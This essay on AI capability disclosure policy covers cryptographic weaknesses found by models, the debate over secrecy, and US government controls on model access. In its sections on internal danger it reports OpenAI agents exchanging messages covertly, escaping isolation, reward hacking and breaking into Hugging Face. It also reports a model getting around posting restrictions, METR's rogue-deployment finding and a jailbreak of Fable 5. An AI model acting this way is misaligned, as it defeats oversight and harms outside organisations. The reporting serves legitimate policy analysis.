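Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, moved the deadline for their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The new deadline may be the most useful thing they revealed about how serious the problem is, because a rushed migration is expensive and neither company would undertake one just for show. But AI companies have unusually valuable secrets and many skilled engineers, so their timetable may not suit a water company.

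The NSA advised listing where each system uses cryptography, dealing with equipment that nobody can update, and moving web connections to newer protocols. Larger versions of established algorithms may serve as a stopgap for systems that aren't ready. CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support. It also recommends hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. Pairing a lattice algorithm with an older one would have provided a second line of defence against either discovery.

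Withholding the name of a weak algorithm makes it harder to decide which systems to convert first. Suppose a bank has 1,200 systems, 300 of them use the weak algorithm, and its engineers can convert 100 systems a month. If they know which algorithm is weak, they can protect all 300 in three months. If they don't know and convert systems in random order, they will have protected only about 75 of the 300 by then and will need nearly a year to reach the last ones. But naming the algorithm would also tell attackers where to search. Whether naming it does more good than harm depends on how hard the attack is to rediscover, and only people with access to the findings can judge that.

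Converting the bank's systems also can't protect the messages it sent last year. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, so even a vague warning is more useful the earlier it comes.

A hurried migration could itself cause important systems to fail. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears something like the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Richard Horne, who heads the British centre, asked most organisations to take a measured approach but urged those with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up.

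### Should companies keep looking for such attacks?

The alarm prompted calls to stop American AI companies from doing cryptographic research. Matt Blaze, the computer scientist who published the master-key attack in 2003, disagreed, writing on the day of the lattice disclosure that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" (Blaze, 2026). He saw much to criticise about Anthropic, but not its attempts to make disruptive discoveries in cryptography. Cryptography improves because people find weaknesses, some of them inconvenient.

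Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made the argument at more length. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing down discovery itself. She supports telling officials and cryptographers first when a result could threaten systems in use and people need time to respond. But she thinks slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

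Goldwasser's reason for continuing the research also limits how much secrecy can help, because adversaries might need only months to make the same discoveries, while the migration takes years.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The Rupture Brief pointed out that the companies were using this argument to defend findings that outsiders can't see. The objection has some force, since people trust an old algorithm partly because thousands of researchers have attacked it and published their results. When an attack is kept secret, only two companies and some officials learn that the algorithm is weaker than people thought. Everyone else keeps trusting it or, since 2 December, distrusts every older algorithm equally.

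CIRG asks AI companies to report their failed attacks as well as their successes, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each one. An algorithm that has withstood a million dollars' worth of AI attacks deserves more confidence than one that nobody has tested. But these reports can expose an attack that a company is keeping secret. If it tests ten well-known algorithms and publishes reports on the nine that resisted, readers can work out which one did not. To protect the secret, the company would have to withhold some of those nine reports too, or wait until it could publish everything.

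Deciding what is safe to share is hard because a result with no obvious connection to encryption can end up in an attack. OpenAI's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a puzzle about on–off switches. In a footnote, CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use that refutation. The attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The improvement is probably too small to matter at real key sizes, but researchers had turned a published theorem about puzzles into a better attack on cryptography within five weeks.

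In July Anthropic published an attack by one of its Mythos models on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had not yet become a standard. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits. Each bit doubles the work an attack requires, so going from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Green was most concerned that the model had done this by combining and extending tools specialists already knew, without inventing fundamentally new mathematics.

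To withhold everything that might contribute to an attack, a developer would therefore have to withhold a large part of mathematics, including results that help defenders. It seems more practical to withhold working attacks on systems in use, publish the rest, and accept that some of it will turn out to help attackers. That rule would allow publication of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the lattice papers.

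### Who gets to know

On 4 December, Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, wrote the most detailed criticism of the secrecy. NIST is responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, yet it had published only one short statement, late on 3 December, and had not linked to it from its home page. In the statement, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards. NIST did not name any algorithm and did not appear to address the private findings.

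That left the NSA as the best source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it because it also breaks codes. Academic experts who might have explained the problem said little. Soghoian understood that those who knew had promised secrecy and would risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. An embargo that silences the best-informed people leaves public discussion to those who know less, as the guesses made that week show.

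Soghoian also asked whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, and kept quiet to exploit them, it wasted years in which the migration could have gone ahead calmly. He offered no evidence that it knew, and only people with access to classified information could say. The American government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers the procedure biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

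The lattice disclosure offers a partial answer to these complaints. Outside cryptographers saw the results before publication and made a numerical estimate of the danger, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic or the NSA for one. A similar panel could study the secret weaknesses and publish only a rough cost for the attack, such as whether it would take a thousand dollars or more computing power than any country owns. Attackers would learn from a low estimate that the weaknesses were worth looking for. But hospitals and banks would learn whether they had weeks or years, which they still did not know after two official warnings and a joint statement.

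## What is lost when a capability is kept quiet?

When developers keep a capability secret, banks and hospitals can't tell how quickly they need to replace their cryptography. Some critics object that companies hide what their models can do. Others object that companies use powerful models nobody else can use or study, and announcing that such a model exists isn't enough to satisfy these critics.

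### Would sharing test results make people safer?

Paul Christiano argued against secrecy about capabilities in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He had helped to start ARC Evals (later METR), which was testing language models as agents that carry out tasks over many steps. He wanted the team to publish its tasks, its scores and its impressions of each model's strengths and weaknesses. He said much less about methods, though he would have accepted revealing small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

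Christiano's main reason for disclosure was that people underestimate AI. A developer that underestimates its model may spend too little on protecting it from theft, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments react mostly to demonstrated capabilities. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from powerful AI by tens of per cent. Publishing results would attract investment and speed up AI development, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger than that harm.

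He thought the cost was small partly because the people driving AI forward already knew what their models could do, so reports mainly informed outsiders. Methods were also spreading without help. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered the trick of having it write out its reasoning. And faster progress today uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now gives back $r$ days later, and that a later day is worth $v$ times as much to people working on safety. The net gain, measured in today's days, is

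$$rv - 1.$$

For work on agents, Christiano guessed that $r$ was 0.5 and $v$ about 2, which gives a gain of zero. He was open to values of $r$ from 0 to 0.9, so the result could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

This calculation is out of date because it assumed that agents were neglected, with companies perhaps spending millions of dollars on them and billions on larger models. By 2026 a single agent project, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, would have cost a customer millions of dollars. Christiano expected that accelerating heavily funded areas would give back little time later, and if $r$ is only 0.1, each day of acceleration loses 0.8 of a day.

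He also considered agents unusually safe because they would work in steps that people could read. He expected them to become about as useful as humans before showing any serious reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). But reward hacking was a main cause of the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's investigators could still read much of the agents' reasoning, so he was partly right about readable steps.

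Christiano's main argument holds up better, since people can benefit from understanding AI whether or not agents are safe. If his ratio was roughly right in 2023, acceleration would have to do at least five times as much harm as he thought to outweigh the benefits. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefits. Governments have reacted to what they learned about AI models, as when the American government had Claude Fable 5 suspended in June 2026. But Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, suspects that officials did not understand how Fable's safeguards differed from those of Mythos. If so, they needed more detailed information than they had.

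Christiano was writing mainly about the risk of AI systems taking over, and his argument is weaker for misuse. If publication mostly informs outsiders, that is good when they are legislators and scientists, but publishing hacking results also informs criminals who had not taken AI seriously. His reasoning is therefore a stronger argument for publishing evidence that a model can recognise when it is being tested than for publishing how often it can break into a hospital's computers.

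### Danger inside the company

A model can cause harm even while its developer withholds it from the public. METR pointed out in January 2025 that thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, and a model working as an agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Tests that a company runs just before release come too late to prevent any of this. METR compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strict precautions long before they have a product.

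In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not yet have the means to make such a deployment very hard to stop, but METR expected that to change substantially in the coming months.

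OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. In May and June the company had begun training several research models it did not plan to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant it was. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests. In one test, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these went looking for answers in other companies' systems.

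Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and publicly admitted its role the next day. METR had recommended testing models earlier, but that would not have prevented this break-in, which happened during a test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking skill.

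An earlier public announcement might not have helped Hugging Face much either. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the attack matched industry forecasts, and it had detected the intrusion with its own AI tools. It needed a call from OpenAI, but OpenAI couldn't call until it noticed what its agents were doing. Better monitoring would have helped more than another warning that AI can hack.

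Internal models can also reveal their developer's secrets. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

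METR's proposals were modest compared with these events. It wanted companies to publish their policies for disclosing dangerous capabilities and for managing the risks of internal use, and to protect whistleblowers better. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from IAPS, the institute that proposed the clearing house, also calls for rules on internal use. METR did not ask companies to announce every capability at once, and it conceded that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft. With a public warning, people would learn that they were exposed to a risk, but thieves could also learn which company to target. The risk would remain until the company improved its security or stopped using the model.

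### Decisions left to a few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more worried about who makes the decisions. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he imagines a company that has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The company keeps it secret for months while using it to build something stronger. A few dozen employees must judge whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials decides which of their concerns to take seriously. Officials hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak the secret. Even if the system is safe, the people who control it have enormous power over everyone else.

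Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared it would start a race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The Soviet case only partly supports Kokotajlo's argument, because years of spies' reports influenced Stalin's government much less than Hiroshima did. His argument is stronger when applied to rival AI companies, which were already spending heavily when OpenAI matched most of Mythos Preview's hacking skill within three weeks.

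He guessed in 2025 that the public typically heard of a leading capability three to nine months after it first existed. The wait has sometimes been shorter since then. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using the model internally, and OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra's hacking skill within a day. But both companies chose to make those announcements. The public learned about the research model behind the July incident because the model had broken into another company.

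Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies keep the weights secret but publish their best internal scores once a model passes a set threshold. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument for why they believe they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. At least 10,000 outside researchers could query the models the companies use internally, under heavy monitoring. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for dangerous behaviour, though he accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions.

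Kokotajlo therefore objects to secrecy about both capabilities and the reasoning behind safety decisions, and he wants wider access for research. Wider access is the hardest of these to defend. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview when only about 50 organisations were authorised to use it. With 10,000 researchers, a company would have many more accounts to protect, and some users might try to distill the model. Publishing scores and safety cases is less risky. They can still show rivals where progress is fastest, but a company could publish them without giving anyone access to the model.

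### Does delay make the next jump larger?

AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), written while the public still had no access to Mythos, recommends that companies not delay releasing a model unless they also slow development and their own use of the model. Its main concern is the gap between the models that companies use and those available to everyone else. If the gap grows, progress may outrun society's ability to understand and respond to it. The public also loses tools that could help people reason, coordinate and do safety research. The internal model may already be building its successor, in which case a safety check just before release comes too late to influence the successor's goals.

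The length of a delay affects how far behind the public is more than how much capability jumps between public releases. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a company that releases every model four months late uses models internally that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its public models can. Each public release is still a step of the usual size. The jump is larger if the company holds back several models and then releases the latest one, or if a rival releases something similar without warning. Nine months of progress arriving at once would mean tasks nearly four times as long.

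The essay acknowledges that the best strategy against misuse might be to keep the gap constantly wide, so that defenders always have stronger models than attackers, but says companies probably wouldn't have the discipline to do this or want to bear the cost. According to the essay, delay reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and probably makes things worse in the long run. It says the biggest drawback of release may be that other companies would use the model to speed up their own AI research.

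OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion about release for different reasons. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and to introduce regulation while the stakes are fairly low. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained that the company withheld GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. It had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of improving systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

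Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. According to The Decoder, he argued that the model's staged release was already gradual deployment. The record supports him, since OpenAI used the time between versions to study their effects. A company can be cautious about a model and still learn from letting people use it.

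OpenAI's case depends on progress being steady enough for lessons from one model to apply to the next. Mythos Preview was an awkward exception because it was well ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, raises a more basic objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025). It argues that if there is a decent chance that an AI system could cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. This is a strong objection to learning by trial and error with the most dangerous systems, but a much weaker one for a model that writes convincing spam.

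OpenAI also makes money from releasing models, which is a reason to be wary of its claim that release is good for safety. But its 2025 statement allows for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit it to trusted users or release the model's outputs instead of the model. A developer whose model finds software flaws, for example, could release the patches.

The arguments from OpenAI and AI Futures Project are both about access. A warning would still reduce the surprise, because people who read a model's scores in April would know roughly what to expect from a similar model released in June. But without access, they wouldn't know what the model was like to work with, or discover uses and failures that the developer had missed. The essay also guesses that giving a model to selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release. OpenAI's experience with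 its long-running model suggests that a much smaller group can learn some of the same lessons. Limited internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company used them to design better tests and monitoring before restoring access.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

A developer can prove that its model has a capability by using it. Anthropic, for instance, could point to patched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Proving that a model lacks a capability is much harder, because a failed test may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Outsiders therefore have the most trouble checking the claims they most want to rely on, such as an assurance that a model is safe to use internally. They may also suspect that an alarming announcement is marketing, as Anthropic's critics did in April.

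The July incident showed how much outsiders depend on the company for information. In August members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask when it had learned of the attack, which models were involved and what data they had accessed. They also asked the company to release its logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August but identified the main model only as "Internal Model 1", comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

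OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that they had six days on the company's premises to understand an incident in which thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Their report ran to 91 pages. The newsletter Platformer noted that OpenAI had given them access voluntarily and was not required to publish so much detail itself.

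Such invitations can produce real criticism. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood finished three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. But an outsider who wants to be invited back has reason to be tactful. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Companies could withdraw silently until they approved the use of their private information, so a fifth company could have taken part and left without readers knowing. Companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement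 on some earlier arrangements.

Verifying a claim about a model requires access to it, but not every outsider needs that access. A few independent testers could confirm that a model can break into networks and publish their conclusion without revealing the method, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. Other people would then have to trust the testers instead of the developer, which is easier when the developer can't choose the testers or stop them from publishing.

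### Those who are not told

Early notice usually goes to the people and organizations the developer already knows or considers most important, but others may be just as exposed. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used in thousands of products has no reason to put other work aside if nobody tells her that a model can find its flaws, while a large company with early access can already start repairing its own code. Hospitals in a country whose government has not received a briefing are in the same position as the volunteer.

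The evidence for this harm is still limited. Most countries had no members in Glasswing even after it expanded, but there is no well-documented case of attackers harming someone because a developer had told others first. Many of the volunteers Anthropic did contact received more reports than they could handle, so earlier notice would help them only if it came with money or people to do the repairs.

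Unequal access to models has caused a documented problem. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. The requests contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish analysing an attack from attempting one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

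Willison called this the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes software harder to secure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) emphasised that the company tried American models before turning to a Chinese one. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the safeguards themselves were not the problem. At the time, no leading developer offered people responding to an attack a verified way to bypass them. Hugging Face agreed that the episode was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

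Anthropic's October programme may solve part of this problem for security teams that apply in advance. A small company that has never heard of the programme will probably not discover that it needs access until it is under attack. It would then need a model that could analyse the attack immediately, and knowing that AI can hack would not help it.

### What a public warning would change

Suppose a developer announced a dangerous capability and published the test scores, but withheld the method and the model.

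| Concern | What critics want opened up | Would the warning help? |
|---|---|---|
| People underestimate AI (Christiano) | Capabilities and test results | Yes, if the scores are detailed enough |
| Unreleased models are dangerous (METR) | Policies on internal use and security | A little: people learn of the risk, but it remains |
| A few people decide (Kokotajlo) | Capabilities, safety cases and access for researchers | Partly: the public can object, but researchers can't study the model |
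| Delay widens the gap (AI Futures Project) | Access for everyone | A little: people are less surprised but gain no experience |
| Outsiders can't check claims | Access for independent testers | No, unless testers confirm it |
| Some defenders are left out | Capabilities and access to tools | It gives everyone notice, but not the tools |

None of these critics' arguments requires the developer to publish a method of attack. The people who repair a flaw need its details, but the developer can send those privately. Giving people access to the model is harder to separate from giving them the method, because someone who can use the model freely may be able to get the method out of it. Public release therefore depends heavily on safeguards, and safeguards that also block defenders are a serious problem.

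In the infusion pump example, the public learns of the capability in September. If the developer published a warning in March, when it discovered the capability, hospitals could disconnect some pumps from their networks and watch the others more closely, even without knowing how the attack worked. A small manufacturer that the developer had overlooked could ask for the details about its own pumps. Legislators could ask why the company was still using the model and who had checked its security.

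The warning would also reach criminals who had never thought of attacking pumps. They would still need a model capable of the attack. If an open-weight one took seven months to arrive, as it did after Mythos Preview, they would have it in October. Under the original plan, hospitals would have heard only a month earlier, and the developer would be relying on every manufacturer to have shipped a fix and every hospital to have installed it.

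## Can the norm hold among competitors, and what does the law require?

A developer that keeps quiet about a capability is immediately at a disadvantage, because customers and investors favour the company that seems to be ahead and scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes first. If a rival announces the same capability a week later, the developer has given up these benefits to give defenders one more week to prepare.

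Suppose two developers have found the same dangerous capability, and the publicity is worth 100 in total. If they announce it together, they get 50 each, but if one goes first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Any announcement before defenders are ready leads to attacks, and each developer then loses 20 through lawsuits and lost trust. The table shows what one developer ends up with.

| What this developer does | If the other waits | If the other announces early |
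|---|---|---|
| Waits | 50 | 0 |
| Announces early | 60 | 30 |

Each company does better by announcing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore announce early and get 30 each, when they would have got 50 each by waiting. This result depends on how much of the harm the companies bear themselves. If each expected to lose 35 from the attacks, announcing early while the other waited would bring it only 45, so each would wait as long as it trusted the other to wait too. Legal liability could therefore support the norm even without an agreement.

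Competing developers find it harder to keep quiet about a capability than to keep the method secret. OpenAI drew plenty of attention to Astra in August without publishing a method or a score, and publishing methods helps rivals. Developers therefore have selfish reasons to reveal roughly what a public warning would contain. They find it much harder to hold back a product while a competitor sells a similar one.

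### The unilateralist's curse

Developers that cared only about the public good could still disclose too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one member wrongly estimates its value as positive, however many others judge correctly. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

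If $N$ developers could each disclose a capability, and each has an independent chance $p$ of wrongly judging disclosure safe, the chance that at least one discloses is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If six developers each have a 10 per cent chance of error, all six judge correctly about 53 per cent of the time, so the chance of a wrongful disclosure is about 47 per cent. With 12 developers, that chance is 72 per cent.

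The risk of a leak depends on how many people could disclose the secret, which may be far more than the number of companies. If 1,000 people know a secret and each has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding that the public should hear it, the chance that somebody tells is 63 per cent. An embargo that covers partners, contractors and outside reviewers can easily include that many people.

The GPT-2 copies of 2019 may be an example, since several groups held theirs back until the two Brown graduates published theirs. But OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, so the graduates may have been right and everyone else too cautious. The formula gives the chance of a mistake only when disclosure is in fact harmful.

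Developers' judgements are also unlikely to be independent, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire from one another. If all six always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would fall to 10 per cent. If they reached a common verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 28 per cent. But when developers think alike, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and none of them will notice a shared mistake.

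Correlation does more damage when the mistake is wrongful silence. If one developer's warning is enough, independent judgement protects the public very well, because the public goes unwarned only if all six developers wrongly stay silent. But if a warning needs everyone's consent, any one developer can block it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling an initiative, and their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify. The table assumes six developers that each have a 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly.

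| Situation | What goes wrong | Independent judgements | Identical judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure would do harm | At least one discloses | 47% | 10% |
| The public needs a warning, and any developer can give it | All six stay silent | One in a million | 10% |
| The public needs a warning, and all six must agree to it | At least one refuses | 47% | 10% |

These figures also assume that all six developers have the capability. When only one has it, no other developer can disclose it if that one wrongly stays silent, and only its own chance of error matters. The curse is therefore a reason for caution about capabilities that many developers share, but it gives a sole owner little reason to stay quiet.

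### Could developers lift the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which members of such a group act alone less often. For example, if six developers voted and disclosed only when at least four agreed, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would fall from 47 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. But a developer can't put a capability to a vote without telling the other five about it, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information may itself be the step in dispute.

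Developers could also demand stronger evidence before acting. In one example by Bostrom and colleagues, where the errors are as large as the usual differences in value, each of four members should act only if its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. In practice, a developer that expected the other five to disagree would ask what it might have missed. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* discusses how members can also learn from what others do. But a developer can't learn much from its rivals' silence, since they may be cautious or may lack the capability.

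Bostrom and colleagues describe several awkward consequences of the principle. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, although much of the public might have voted for it. A vote among AI companies has the same defect, because the hospitals and banks at risk have no say. Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, observes that people tend to invoke the curse to stop somebody else from acting. The warning is fair, because companies could use the principle to justify silence.

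Shared thresholds avoid some of these problems, because developers can agree in advance on what counts as dangerous without revealing what they have found. Anthropic has begun to draft a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under the draft described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a jailbreak would score higher if it took the user further beyond existing tools, worked for more kinds of attack, needed less skill to turn into an attack, and was easier to find out about. A similar scale for capabilities would let a developer check its judgement against a common standard. It would also make developers' judgements more alike, so a badly chosen threshold would mislead all of them.

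Joint announcements remove the reward for going first. When Anthropic and OpenAI issued their cryptography statement together in December 2026, neither could claim to have beaten the other. Joint announcements are easiest when two companies already know they have similar findings. With more companies, there is a greater risk that one will refuse to sign, so the group should agree beforehand that any member may issue a warning alone after a set date.

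A developer can protect its claim to a discovery by publishing a hash, as Anthropic did with its flaw reports in April. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed, dated notes from scientists for the same purpose since the eighteenth century. For sealing to reward a developer for waiting, prize committees and journals would have to honour the sealed date, and somebody would have to stop companies from sealing 100 guesses and opening only the correct one. Sealing also doesn't help a company that is losing customers.

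Competition law limits all of these arrangements. American and European law forbid rivals to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay a product can look very similar to such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the American Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society said the ban protected public safety. *Coordinated Pausing* raised the same legal concern about joint halts to development.

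An agreement about warnings is easier to defend than one about products, because companies that publish a warning on the same day can still compete on price and quality. In 2014 the US competition authorities said properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. Developers would face even less legal risk if a government set the disclosure dates, or if each company independently adopted a published standard.

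### The American order on early access

The American government has mostly tried to control who can use powerful models, not what developers say about them. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking skill.

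A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the order lets the developer give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The law firm King & Spalding's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, differs from the order by counting the 30 days back from public release, which normally comes later. If Anthropic had followed the order with Mythos Preview, officials could have tested the model before Apple or Google used it.

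The order doesn't require anyone to warn the public. It creates a Treasury-led "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a different clearinghouse in 2024, for reports on models' capabilities.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss important models if developers decline to take part or the definition is too narrow. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers. These weaknesses would matter less if developers felt free to refuse but rarely did. However, events ten days after the signing made the framework look much less voluntary.

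### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department imposed the ban under its export-control powers, and that it included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Export lawyers call this kind of access a "deemed export" (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the defenders using Mythos 5.

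The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried produced the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

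Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, also read it and told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. If other models could already do what Amazon described, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers while depriving defenders of a strong tool.

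On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to send them its threat reports before publishing them.

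The public learned about the directive from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

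### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing without rules

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 companies got access on 26 June.

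CAISI tested the model, and officials cleared a wider launch on 7 July (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. OpenAI staged the release but not the disclosure, since it had described the model publicly on the first day. In that announcement, it objected to making the process a long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

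In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. He argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. But he objects that secret rules would let an administration favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a model before an election. He wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction and to let companies challenge it in court.

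The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for staged disclosure because, if the framework does prevent such sharing, hospitals abroad could have to wait for warnings based on American tests. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

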